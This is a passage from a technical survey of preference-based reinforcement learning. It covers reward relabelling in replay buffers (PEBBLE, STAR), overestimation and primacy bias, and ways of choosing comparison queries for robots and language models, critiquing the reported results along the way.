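$$\text{target} = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the reward for that step and $V(s')$ is the critic's current estimate of the return from the next observation onwards. Training moves the critic's output towards the target, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates.

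Suppose γ is 0.99 and $V(s')$ is 2. When the agent took the step, the reward model scored it 1.0, so the target was 1.0 + 1.98 = 2.98. Raters then mark down several clips that show the same movement, and the new reward model scores the step −0.5, so the target should now be 1.48. If the buffer still contains the old reward, the critic keeps learning a value about twice as high as it should be, and the policy keeps favouring a movement that people have rejected.

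The error also spreads to earlier steps, because the estimate for each step is used in the target for the step before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every reward along a very long stretch of behaviour is too high by 0.1, the estimated returns end up too high by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

Christiano and colleagues largely avoided this by using on-policy algorithms, but the changing reward still caused some trouble. TRPO, the algorithm they used for the robot tasks, limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on that limit to keep the agent exploring. This may not be enough when the reward changes, so they adjusted the bonus TRPO gives for varied actions, which was the only setting of the learning algorithm they changed.

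### Computing rewards on demand

Ibarz and colleagues handled the changing reward by leaving rewards out of the replay buffer. Each entry records an observation, an action and the next observation. When the algorithm draws a batch of entries for training, the current reward model computes their rewards.

The buffer held the agent's latest million steps, and the algorithm drew 32 of them after every fourth step of play, or eight draws for each new step. The reward model stayed fixed during each round of 100,000 steps, so each version computed rewards for about 800,000 draws.

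The algorithm still uses one piece of old information, the gap between the critic's estimate and the target when it last checked a step. It draws steps with larger gaps more often, but it checks a step's gap only when it adds or draws that step. A step whose reward has just changed a lot can therefore wait a while before the algorithm draws it again.

In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues say they showed "for the first time" that unsupervised pretraining and off-policy learning can significantly improve sample and feedback efficiency. That claim is fair if it refers to the gain in efficiency, but they were not the first to train an off-policy agent on a reward model learned from comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues had done so in 2018, though without showing that off-policy learning saves labels. Without demonstrations, their agents with 6,800 labels scored higher than the 2017 on-policy agents with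 5,500 in Breakout (100 points against 20) and Enduro (1,600 against 0), lower in Beamrider (3,000 against 10,000) and Qbert (5,800 against 13,000), and about the same in Pong and Seaquest.

### How *PEBBLE* relabels its buffer

*PEBBLE* keeps rewards in the buffer and replaces all of them whenever the reward model changes. A run goes like this:

1. The agent explores without labels, and the software stores each step with its exploration reward.
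2. The software selects pairs of clips and the teacher compares them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer.
5. The agent continues to act. The software stores each new step with a reward from the current model, and SAC updates the critic and the policy on random batches from the buffer.
6. After a fixed number of steps, 20,000 on the walking and running tasks, the program returns to step 2. When the label budget runs out, only step 5 continues.

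The first relabelling replaces the exploration rewards, so the steps the robot spent rolling around for novelty become training data for walking.

Later systems also relabel stored experience. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) relabels two buffers, one for exploration and one for recent experience. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), in which a language model makes the comparisons, first fills a small buffer by training the agent on an arbitrary reward. Relabelling later removes that reward from the buffer, but the reward still influenced which situations the agent visited.

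### What relabelling costs

If the buffer holds a million steps and the ensemble has three reward models, one relabelling takes three million predictions. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this heavy computation the main limitation of *PEBBLE*. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), also warn that relabelling can become computationally intensive as the buffer grows.

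Relabeling seems to add little computation for robots that receive their joint positions as numbers. With 1,400 labels on the two-legged walker, *PEBBLE* relabels its buffer ten times as the buffer grows from about 10,000 steps to 190,000. In total, it relabels roughly a million steps, which takes three million predictions. During the same period, SAC draws about 200 million stored steps to train the critic and the policy, assuming its usual one update per environment step.

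Bai and colleagues use more demanding settings, with a labelling session every 5,000 steps and a buffer that can hold a million steps. Once the buffer is full, relabelling would take 600 predictions per environment step. That would still be less computation than training SAC, which uses batches of 1,024 stored steps and has critic and policy networks with layers four times as wide as those of the reward models. Relabelling also stops when the labels run out.

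Camera images increase the computation needed for each prediction and the storage needed for the buffer. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* stores an image with every step and gives the buffer a fixed capacity to limit both storage and reward computation.

Relabelling saves computation over predicting rewards on demand only if the algorithm draws each stored step often enough between changes to the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues needed about 8 predictions per environment step to compute rewards on demand. Relabelling a full buffer after each round would have taken 10, so the choice made little difference. With batches of 1,024 and three reward models, *PEBBLE* would need 3,072 predictions per step on demand, far more than relabelling requires.

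### What *PEBBLE* achieved with synthetic labels

On all three walking and running tasks, *PEBBLE* matched SAC trained on the true reward, using 1,400 labels from a synthetic teacher. Preference PPO received up to 2,100 labels and did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

Each method had its own reference because SAC and PPO perform differently even when the reward is known. The final scores of *PEBBLE* and Preference PPO alone would have reflected both the quality of the learned rewards and the quality of the two algorithms. Using separate references still doesn't isolate the effect of replay, since *PEBBLE* also explored before training and selected its comparisons differently.

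Lee and colleagues also tried six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with random starting and goal positions. *PEBBLE* matched SAC and beat Preference PPO on all six, but it needed many more labels than for walking. It used between 2,500 and 10,000 labels for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At 750 labels an hour, 10,000 labels would take a person 13 hours and 50,000 would take 67. Relabelling makes better use of each answer, but these tasks still need more answers than most people would be willing to give.

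Lee and colleagues tested what relabelling contributes by adding the parts of *PEBBLE* one at a time on the four-legged walker, with 1,400 labels. Relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding pretraining made learning faster still and raised the final performance.

This was a single task, but another experiment supports the same conclusion. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts training with poor-quality experience and gives every step a reward of zero. Normally the reward model later replaces these zeros. Keeping them fixed instead worsened performance on the two-legged walker. The feedback in that test consisted of scores rather than comparisons, but this shouldn't matter much here, because stored rewards become outdated in the same way whatever kind of feedback trained the model.

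### Behaviours taught with 50 to 200 labels

Lee and colleagues also labelled one-second clips themselves to teach behaviours that have no ready-made reward, spending at most an hour on each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Human labels |
|---|---|
| A cart swings a pole round | 50 |
| A one-legged hopper does a backflip | 50 |
| A four-legged robot waves a front leg | 200 |
| A two-legged walker uses both legs | 200 |

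The last of these corrected the one-legged walk that the benchmark's hand-written reward had produced. The researchers could also teach variations, such as waving a different leg or spinning in the opposite direction, so the behaviours had not arisen by chance during exploration.

The backflip is the closest comparison with the 2017 work, which used about 900 labels for one, about 18 times as many as the 50 used here. But a backflip has no true score, so nobody can check that the two were equally good. The raters had also designed the algorithm, and probably knew better than a hired rater would which answers would help it.

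### Why fewer steps can mean fewer labels

If an agent learns in fewer steps, people can stop labelling sooner. Replay also lets the agent learn more from each label. Suppose a new label leads the reward model to give a lower reward for dragging a foot. An on-policy agent learns from this change only when it drags a foot again. With replay, relabelling lowers the reward for every stored step in which the robot dragged a foot, so the critic can learn from thousands of examples before the robot takes another step. Relabelling also raises the reward for a stored step in which the robot lifted its foot properly, even if it did so only once, during exploration.

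Fewer environment steps don't necessarily mean less computing. For the walker, Preference PPO collected 100 steps from each of 32 parallel simulations, 3,200 in all, before each round of updates. If it went over them ten times, it processed 32,000 steps. SAC draws 1,024 stored steps after every new one, so it processes about 3.3 million for the same amount of new experience. By this rough measure, PPO could take a hundred times as many environment steps as SAC for the same amount of computing. In a fast simulator, PPO may well finish first even though it needs more experience.

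The opposite is true of a physical robot. At 20 steps a second, 200,000 steps take less than three hours, and a hundred times as many would take more than eleven days without a break. Running 32 copies at once would require 32 robots.

### Overfitting to early experience

Reusing stored steps requires no new steps in the environment, so the networks can be updated more often without collecting more data. The replay ratio is the number of updates per environment step. Ibarz and colleagues used a ratio of 0.25, while SAC normally uses 1.

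Random draws don't reuse all experience equally. If the buffer holds $n$ steps and each batch contains $B$, a given step appears in a batch $B/n$ times on average. With one batch per environment step, a step stored at time $t$ will by time $T$ have appeared about

$$\sum_{n=t}^{T} \frac{B}{n} \approx B \ln \frac{T}{t}$$

times. With batches of 1,024, a step stored at time 10,000 appears about 3,070 times by step 200,000. One stored at 100,000 appears 710 times, and one stored at 190,000 only 53 times. The agent trains most on what it did when it was least competent.

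In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case of reuse on a four-legged robot learning to run from its true reward. They let a SAC agent collect 100 steps, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then continued training as usual. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

That training setup is unrealistic, but SAC also performed poorly on the same task with only nine updates per step. When Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the collected experience was not the problem. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the buffer therefore helps.

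The cause of this effect is less settled than the effect itself. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) write in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that newer work attributes it to an early loss of plasticity, the network's ability to learn new targets, rather than to overfitting to early samples. They think heavy reuse amplifies this loss but doesn't cause it, because some Atari agents lose plasticity even at an ordinary replay ratio. They consider training on data and targets that keep changing a more likely cause.

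If so, preference-based agents may be especially exposed, because their earliest rewards come from the fewest labels and they train most on their early experience. Relabelling removes the outdated rewards from the buffer, but it can't undo network updates already based on them. Relabelling also changes the targets for all stored experience at once. These studies trained agents on true rewards, so how much a changing reward model adds to the problem is an open question.

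### Overestimated values

Heavy reuse can also inflate the critic's estimates. The target for a stored step depends on the value of the next observation, which the algorithm computes using the action the current policy would choose. The agent may never have tried that action there.

Suppose three actions are possible at the next observation, each with a true value of 2. The critic estimates 1.9 and 2.1 for two actions that the agent has tried, and 2.9 for one that it hasn't. The policy shifts towards the third action because its estimate is highest. The target then includes 0.99 × 2.9, or 2.87, instead of 1.98, and the mistake passes to the previous step. In ordinary training, the agent eventually tries the third action and learns that it is no better than the others. If the algorithm makes many updates before the agent acts again, the mistake can spread further.

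Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured this on a simulated dog learning to walk. The critic's errors were larger for actions chosen by the current policy than for stored actions held out of training. Overestimation grew as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16, and severe overestimation early in training took a long time to fade. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the experiment with 100,000 early updates on a simpler task and also connected the failure to runaway value estimates.

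Voelcker and colleagues stabilised training at 8 updates per step by replacing 5% of each batch with steps generated by a learned model of the environment. The model predicts what would happen if the current policy acted in a stored situation, so the critic gets some training on actions whose values it would otherwise have to extrapolate.

Relabelling can't fix overestimation, because it corrects rewards only for actions the agent actually took.

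### Errors that relabelling copies

Relabelling relies on the newest reward model being the best one, which it usually is because it has trained on more labels. But if a careless labelling session makes the model worse, relabelling applies its mistakes to the entire buffer and overwrites better rewards. The off-policy agent then trains on those mistakes across all its stored experience, whereas an on-policy agent would encounter them only in situations it visits now. This continues until new labels improve the model and the buffer is relabelled.

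*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* reports an error that relabelling did not repair. Its method assigns zero reward to the starting experience and also trains the reward model on those zeros. This works when the experience is poor. When the researchers instead used steps from a fully trained runner, the method failed because the reward model had learned to give good running no reward.

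### Restraining the reward model and the policy

*STAR* (NeurIPS 2025) builds on *PEBBLE* and adds two restraints, one on the reward model to reduce overconfidence and one on the policy. The plain Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap in total predicted reward between two correctly ranked clips widens. *PEBBLE* limits each step's reward to between −1 and 1, but this still allows a gap of 100 between two 50-step clips.

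Bai and colleagues soften the labels instead. If the teacher prefers clip 1, the training target becomes 1 − ε for clip 1 and ε for clip 2, rather than 1 and 0. The loss is then lowest at a gap of

$$R_1 - R_2 = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With their usual ε of 0.05, the loss is lowest, at 0.20, when the gap between the two sums is 2.94. At a gap of 5 the loss is 0.26, so training narrows a gap that wide. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which also keeps predictions away from certainty, but under their formula a wider gap still lowers the loss slightly, so training doesn't narrow it.

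The second restraint, which deals with untried actions, adds a second critic that computes its targets using only actions in the buffer. In the earlier example, it would exclude the estimate of 2.9 and use a value between 2.0, the average for the two tried actions, and 2.1, the higher of the two. Training then penalizes the policy for straying too far from the actions this critic rates highly. The agent can still try new actions, but a high estimate that isn't based on experience has less influence.

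An earlier method, SEER, from *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024), also both softened the labels and restrained the policy. The paper attributes SEER's efficiency to the same two effects.

Bai and colleagues tested *STAR* on six simulated robot tasks with a synthetic teacher and five runs each. Three of the tasks had 100 labels, and the others had 200, 1,000 and 4,000. They compared it with *PEBBLE* and two of its successors, SURF and MRN. The scores are fractions of what SAC achieved with the true reward.

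| Method | Walking and running | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| MRN | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| *STAR* | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The average is 34.8% above MRN's. Most of that gap comes from the robot arm, where the lead is 63%, compared with 13% on walking and running.

Removing either restraint lowered performance on all three tasks where Bai and colleagues tried it. They measured performance by return for the runner and by success rate for the other two tasks.

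| Task | Full *STAR* | Ordinary labels | Unrestrained policy | Neither restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
| Opening a window | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweeping an object | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

Restraining the policy mattered slightly more than softening the labels. So when labels are very scarce, a good part of the lost performance comes from how the agent uses its reward model, and better labels alone would not recover it. Tasks with few labels also did best with a larger ε, which makes sense if the reward model overfits less with more labels.

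On the two-legged runner, *STAR* overestimated values by 7%, MRN by 25% and SURF by 32%. These figures compare the critic's estimates with returns under the true reward, but the critic learned from the reward model, so some of the difference between methods may come from better reward models rather than better critics.

*STAR* also reports a 29.7% improvement over the best earlier methods when agents are trained entirely from stored experience and existing human labels. This figure is harder to accept than the paper's other headline number, because its own results show much smaller leads over DTR, one of those earlier methods: 58.7 against 55.9 on maze tasks and 91.5 against 88.7 on walking and hopping. On four robot-arm datasets, another earlier method, IPL, beat *STAR* by 79.3 to 77.0. In these tests the buffer never grew and all the labels were available from the start, so the rewards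 could not become outdated.

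## Does choosing the comparisons carefully save labels?

After 190,000 steps, a replay buffer holds 3,800 separate clips of 50 steps, enough to make about 7.2 million pairs. A person who can label 1,400 pairs will see roughly one in 5,000. Many of the rest would not be worth labeling, such as two clips of a robot lying on its back. In the first tests, trying to save labels by picking informative pairs often did no better than picking pairs at random.

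### The best possible question

Ideally, the software would ask the question whose answer improves the agent most. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of information. If $J$ is the return a policy earns, $\pi$ is the current policy, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies that would result from training after each possible answer, the value of a question is

$$P(1 \succ 2)\,J(\pi_1) + P(2 \succ 1)\,J(\pi_2) - J(\pi)$$

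To compute this for one pair, the program would have to update the reward model twice, once for each answer, and then train a policy on each version. Christiano and colleagues considered ten candidate pairs for every one they showed to a rater. For 5,500 Atari labels, that makes 55,000 candidates and 110,000 policies. Even if each policy needed an hour of extra training, the total would be more than 12 years. The program would also need the true reward to measure $J$, and labels are collected because nobody can write that reward down.

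Lee and colleagues call the calculation intractable because it averages over everything the updated policy might do. *OPRIDE* (2026) gets somewhat closer to the ideal in the easier case where all the experience has already been collected. It chooses questions by comparing the estimated values of whole stretches of behaviour, which favours questions whose answers could change which behaviour the policy should follow. Most other methods measure only how uncertain the reward model's prediction is.

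### Disagreement and entropy

Suppose three reward models predict the probability that a person will prefer the first clip of a pair. For pair A they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. For pair B all three predict 0.5.

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the three predictions | 0.107 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the three entropies | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |

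Disagreement sampling picks the pairs with the highest variance, so it picks A. Entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted probability is close to 0.5. It ranks A and B equally if the software averages the predictions before computing the entropy, and ranks B higher if the software averages the entropies.

The answer to A is more useful for deciding between the models. If the three models start out equally plausible and the person prefers the first clip in A, the first model becomes nine times as plausible as the third. The answer to B leaves all three as plausible as before. On average, an answer to A provides 0.35 bits of information about which model is right and an answer to B provides none, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

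Pair B may show two equally good clips, in which case the correct prediction would stay at 0.5 no matter how many labels were collected. But the three models may also agree because they were trained on much the same labels and have the same gap in their data. Disagreement sampling would then miss a pair worth labeling. Entropy sampling might select that pair, and it can be used with a single reward model.

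Both methods can also favour pairs that look too similar for people to judge. *SENIOR* therefore picks pairs in which the robot visibly moves, and moves in different directions in the two clips. Combined with an exploration method, this way of choosing pairs beat five other methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks and four physical ones, but that result doesn't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

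### Early comparisons with random choice

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement sampling in their main experiments, then tested choosing comparisons at random, with 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari. On some tasks, the agent did worse with disagreement sampling than with random choice. They call disagreement sampling "a crude approximation" to the value of information.

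Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of ensemble and found no improvement over random choice. It also slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it and picked all their clips at random.

The results in *PEBBLE* depended on the task. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random choice on the four-legged walker with 1,400 labels, but neither did on the two-legged walker or runner. Among the robot-arm tasks, the methods differed little for closing a drawer or opening a window, but the uncertainty-based ones generally did better on the four harder tasks. These results are averages over ten runs, which makes them better evidence than most in this field. They suggest that selection matters more when the task is difficult, perhaps because random pairs already cover a simple task well enough.

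An ensemble of three also measures uncertainty poorly, because the variance of three predictions is very noisy. Software that keeps the pair with the highest variance out of ten will often keep one where the models differ by chance. If the software sends questions in a batch, many may concern the same odd movement, and the tenth answer about it adds much less than the first. To avoid this, some researchers group similar candidates and choose from different groups, but doing so takes more computation and often helps little.

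### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose another explanation. A question can improve the reward model overall without helping the agent, because it concerns behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. In their example, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but its supervisor is asked about not harming people. The answer is important, but it doesn't help the robot learn to grip a block.

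They demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square from a region in one corner to the opposite corner. It could move up to one unit in each direction per step, and the true reward was minus its distance from the goal. Each run had eight labels, given one at a time, on clips of five steps. Random choice and disagreement sampling both tended to pick clips from places the current policy rarely visited. The agent learned much faster when only recent clips were chosen. The learned reward was then less faithful to the true one but penalised detours more strictly, which was more useful for reaching the goal.

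The same thing happened on three walking and running tasks. Hu and colleagues found that the current policy had a low likelihood of taking the actions in the clips that *PEBBLE* selected. Selecting clips from recent behaviour instead, with nothing else changed, raised both this likelihood and the agent's performance.

They also give a bound that explains why accuracy near the current policy matters. If the reward model's average error on the steps the policy takes is at most ε, and the critic's own average error there is at most α, the error in the estimated return is at most

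$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Errors elsewhere don't appear in the formula. With γ at 0.99, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the first term from 10 to 5. A label about behaviour the agent has abandoned may not lower it at all. But the bound concerns how well the critic evaluates the current policy. Improving that policy also requires information about actions the agent doesn't yet take, so the bound doesn't show how narrow the questions should be.

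Misalignment doesn't explain all the earlier disappointments either. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy methods already use comparisons of recent behaviour, and the 2017 agents were on-policy. Ibarz and colleagues used a replay buffer but took their clips from the latest round of play. Disagreement sampling didn't consistently help in the 2017 study or in theirs, so the weakness of small ensembles probably also contributed.

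### Recent questions and hybrid replay

The method of Hu and colleagues, called QPA, changes *PEBBLE* in three ways:

1. The software picks clips at random from the ten most recent episodes, or from the last 30 or 60 on the robot-arm tasks. It uses one reward model instead of three.
2. While labelling continues, half of each training batch for the policy and critic comes from those recent episodes and half from the whole buffer. This is hybrid replay.
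3. The software cuts 20 pairs of shorter clips, 35 to 45 steps long, out of each labelled pair and gives them all the original label.

Hybrid replay greatly increases the share of recent experience in each training batch. If an episode has 1,000 steps, the ten most recent episodes make up 5% of a buffer of 200,000 steps. An ordinary batch of 1,024 would contain about 51 of those recent steps. A hybrid batch contains about 538, so the critic trains on more than ten times as many steps of the behaviour that people have just judged. This counteracts ordinary replay's tendency to use early experience most.

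The third change is risky because a shortened clip keeps its label even if the cut removes the behavior the person preferred. For example, a person may have preferred a clip because the robot recovered its balance in the last five steps, and a shorter cut may leave out those steps.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with *PEBBLE* and SURF over five runs, using a synthetic teacher. Both older methods chose their questions by disagreement. Scores are returns for walking, running and standing, and success rates for the robot arm.

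| Task | Labels | *PEBBLE* | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Two-legged runner | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walker | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
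| Arm unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Arm opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

On the two-legged walker, QPA scored higher with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150, which is a real saving, though SURF came close to QPA with 150. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence. On the drawer-opening task, the standard deviation was above 40 percentage points for all three methods, so a seven-point lead over five runs could easily be luck. Hard tasks still need a large label budget, even with better questions. On the humanoid, halving the labels left every method close to failure.

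Adding the changes one at a time showed that asking about recent behaviour helped on its own and worked best with hybrid replay. On some tasks, hybrid replay helped slightly without this change, so part of QPA's lead comes from how the agent trains rather than from what people are asked. Cutting up the labelled clips usually helped.

Hu and colleagues also trained the two-legged runner with 100 labels from two members of the research team. QPA again learned better than *PEBBLE*. The raters could skip pairs they found hard, and these didn't count towards the 100, so they did somewhat more work than the label count shows.

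### How far should questions stray from the current policy?

When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer instead of from recent episodes, performance fell. Clips from old experience include good behaviour only by chance, and answers about the other clips are wasted. With a window of only five episodes, the two clips in a pair were more likely to look alike, and the smaller window didn't always help.

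Recency is only a rough guide to what the policy does now. An old clip may show a movement the robot still uses in its gait, and a recent one may come from just before a large change in the policy. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses clips by their likelihood under the current policy. Hu and colleagues had used the same quantity to diagnose the problem.

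Their method, PoLiCER, also addresses a danger of choosing questions so close to the current policy. The answers then give very local guidance, the reward model overfits to early labels, and the critic overestimates returns. Heo and colleagues monitor the critic's outputs and reset the reward model and critic only when needed. PoLiCER outperformed earlier methods on a range of walking and robot-arm tasks. However, Nikishin and colleagues found that resets can help an off-policy agent even when it is trained on the true reward, so we can't credit all of PoLiCER's lead to better questions.

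Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reward models were reliable on behaviour similar to their labelled clips but did poorly on unfamiliar behaviour. These errors do the most harm when the unfamiliar behaviour is close to what the current policy already does, because the policy may adopt it at the next update.

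Proximal policy exploration first sends the agent into poorly covered regions near its current behaviour. It then selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips for people to compare. On continuous control tasks, the method improved both feedback efficiency and sample efficiency.

This result can be consistent with the finding that broader questions hurt, because the two methods broaden the questions differently. Hu and colleagues added clips from the agent's past, including places it no longer visited. Zhu and colleagues collect new clips from places the agent could reach with a small change in its policy. Answers about these new clips can affect the next update, which brings the method closer to the original ideal of asking whatever would improve the agent.

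All these methods help the agent that is currently training. McKinney and colleagues found that new agents learned badly from reward models trained mostly on clips of skilled behaviour. Focusing the labels even more on one policy's behaviour could make this worse, so someone who wants to reuse the reward model may need to include some comparisons that cover a wider range of behaviour, even though they slow down the original agent's learning.

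### A tenth of the labels for a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied careful selection to a language model at Google DeepMind. Each comparison consisted of a prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, and two responses. After fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy, a Gemma model with nine billion weights, did as well as a model trained with an offline method on 200,000.

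The offline method collects every comparison from the original model's responses, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy. The new method slightly adjusts the reward model and then the policy after every batch of 64 labels, so the next responses come from an improved policy. The score is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training, that a simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

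Asghari and colleagues chose the questions using 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that trains on the labels. The random parts make the 100 predictions differ from the start, and training brings them together only where there are labels. The predictions therefore still differ where all the networks lack data, whereas those of an ordinary ensemble might agree there.

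For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The software computes a predicted probability for each pair with each of the 100 networks, then requests a label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. This is disagreement sampling again, but with 100 predictions per pair instead of three, and always on new responses from the current policy.

One prompt was to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", where choosing between them gives the reward model information about the right answer.

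### The affirmative nudge

Earlier algorithms that trained in small alternating steps improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided it, but both left the model worse than it could have been.

The algorithm trains the policy on pairs of responses. If the reward model predicts that a rater would choose the first response with probability $p$, the algorithm raises or lowers that response's probability in proportion to

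$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

The last term is the affirmative nudge, a small positive constant. Suppose $p$ is 0.73. Without the nudge, the signal is +0.23 for the first response and −0.23 for the second. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.28 and −0.18, so training encourages good responses a little more strongly than it discourages bad ones.

This small change prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't establish why. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes, and it can move to even worse text. The nudge keeps some of it on responses the model already tends to write. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent versions.

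### How much of the gain comes from the questions?

Choosing the comparisons carefully accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The offline method uses labels only on the untrained model's responses, and Christiano and colleagues had already found in 2017 that collecting all the labels at the start works badly. Updating the policy along the way would therefore account for some of the gain, whichever pairs the software chose.

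Asghari and colleagues tested this with a version that makes the same small updates, including the nudge, but picks two of the 16 responses at random. This version also did much better than offline training. Adding the 100 networks and choosing pairs by their disagreement improved the results further. The tenfold figure applies to the whole combination, so the share due to choosing the pairs must be smaller. The larger network on top of the reward model can't explain the improvement, since the other versions gained nothing from one.

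Another experiment suggests that better exploration adds relatively little once training is online. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight language model in three rounds. They used DPO, which adjusts the policy directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and added a bonus for responses unlike those in earlier comparisons.

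The bonus represents the difference between two responses as a vector $\psi$ and is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

where $V$ is a matrix that grows in the directions that earlier comparisons have covered. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and nine comparisons have all had the difference (1, 0). The next comparison in that direction gets 0.32, while one with the difference (0, 1) gets 1. Training therefore favours responses that differ in ways no rater has judged yet.

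On prompts like those used in training, the win rate after three rounds was 74.1% with the bonus and 72.5% with ordinary DPO. On a broader set of prompts, it was 92.8% with the bonus and 91.2% with ordinary DPO. The best earlier exploration method reached 73.2% on the first set and 92.4% on the second. These gains are small, and the same preference model both supplied the labels and scored the results. The bonus helped more on programming problems, where the number of tests passed decided each comparison. It raised the share of medium-difficulty problems solved from 14.5% to 18.8%.

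Zhang and colleagues also found that comparing two responses from the current policy worked better than comparing one from the previous policy with one from the original model. The responses in the second kind of pair are more varied, but choosing between them is often too easy to teach the model much.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with a million labels would match offline training on a billion. No experiment came near either number, since the training set had 200,000 prompts with one comparison each. They fitted a curve to the win rates and extended it:

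$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Reaching a million labels requires extrapolating the new method's curve by a factor of five, and reaching a billion requires extrapolating the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the saving extrapolated from 20,000 labels to a million. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If the true ratio were 1.5, a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels would grow to about 70-fold at a million.

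The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. But when the original model already gives the right one-word answer, another right answer should win only about half the time, so the actual win rate may level off below 100%. The fall in labels from 200,000 to 20,000 was measured, but the thousandfold reduction is a guess about what would happen at a much larger scale.

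Both figures come from simulated raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model trained on real human preferences, scored each response, and the program used these scores to draw each choice at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The same simulator judged the finished models, so the result could differ with human raters.

### Saving labels with computation

Collecting labels on the latest policy's outputs requires training while the labels are still coming in. The simplest way is to retrain from the original model at intervals, using all the labels collected so far. Asghari and colleagues tested this with a new policy every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Shorter intervals save more labels but require more training.

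With 200,000 labels there are 3,125 batches. If each retraining goes through its labels once, the cost of fitting the reward model looks like this:

| Training schedule | Batches processed |
|---|---|
| Offline, once at the end | 3,125 |
| From scratch every 400 batches | about 14,300 |
| From scratch after every batch | about 4.9 million |
| Small update after every batch | 3,125 |

Small updates give the program a fresh policy for every batch of questions without repeating the earlier training. Preventing the collapse mattered so much because, without the nudge, small updates were unstable and the stable schedule required more training.

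The new method generates more text per label than offline training, but less in total. For each label it generates 32 responses, with 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for another prompt that needs no label. Offline training generates four per label, two for the rater and two more when it trains the policy. The new method therefore generates 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, while offline training generates 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

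Measuring the disagreement also takes little extra computation. The 100 networks share the main body of the reward model and add less than 5% to its nine billion weights, while even three separate reward models of that size would triple the number. On robot tasks the networks are small enough for an ensemble to be practical, but Hu and colleagues got better results with one reward model and random questions about recent behaviour, which also cut the computation needed to relabel the buffer to about a third.

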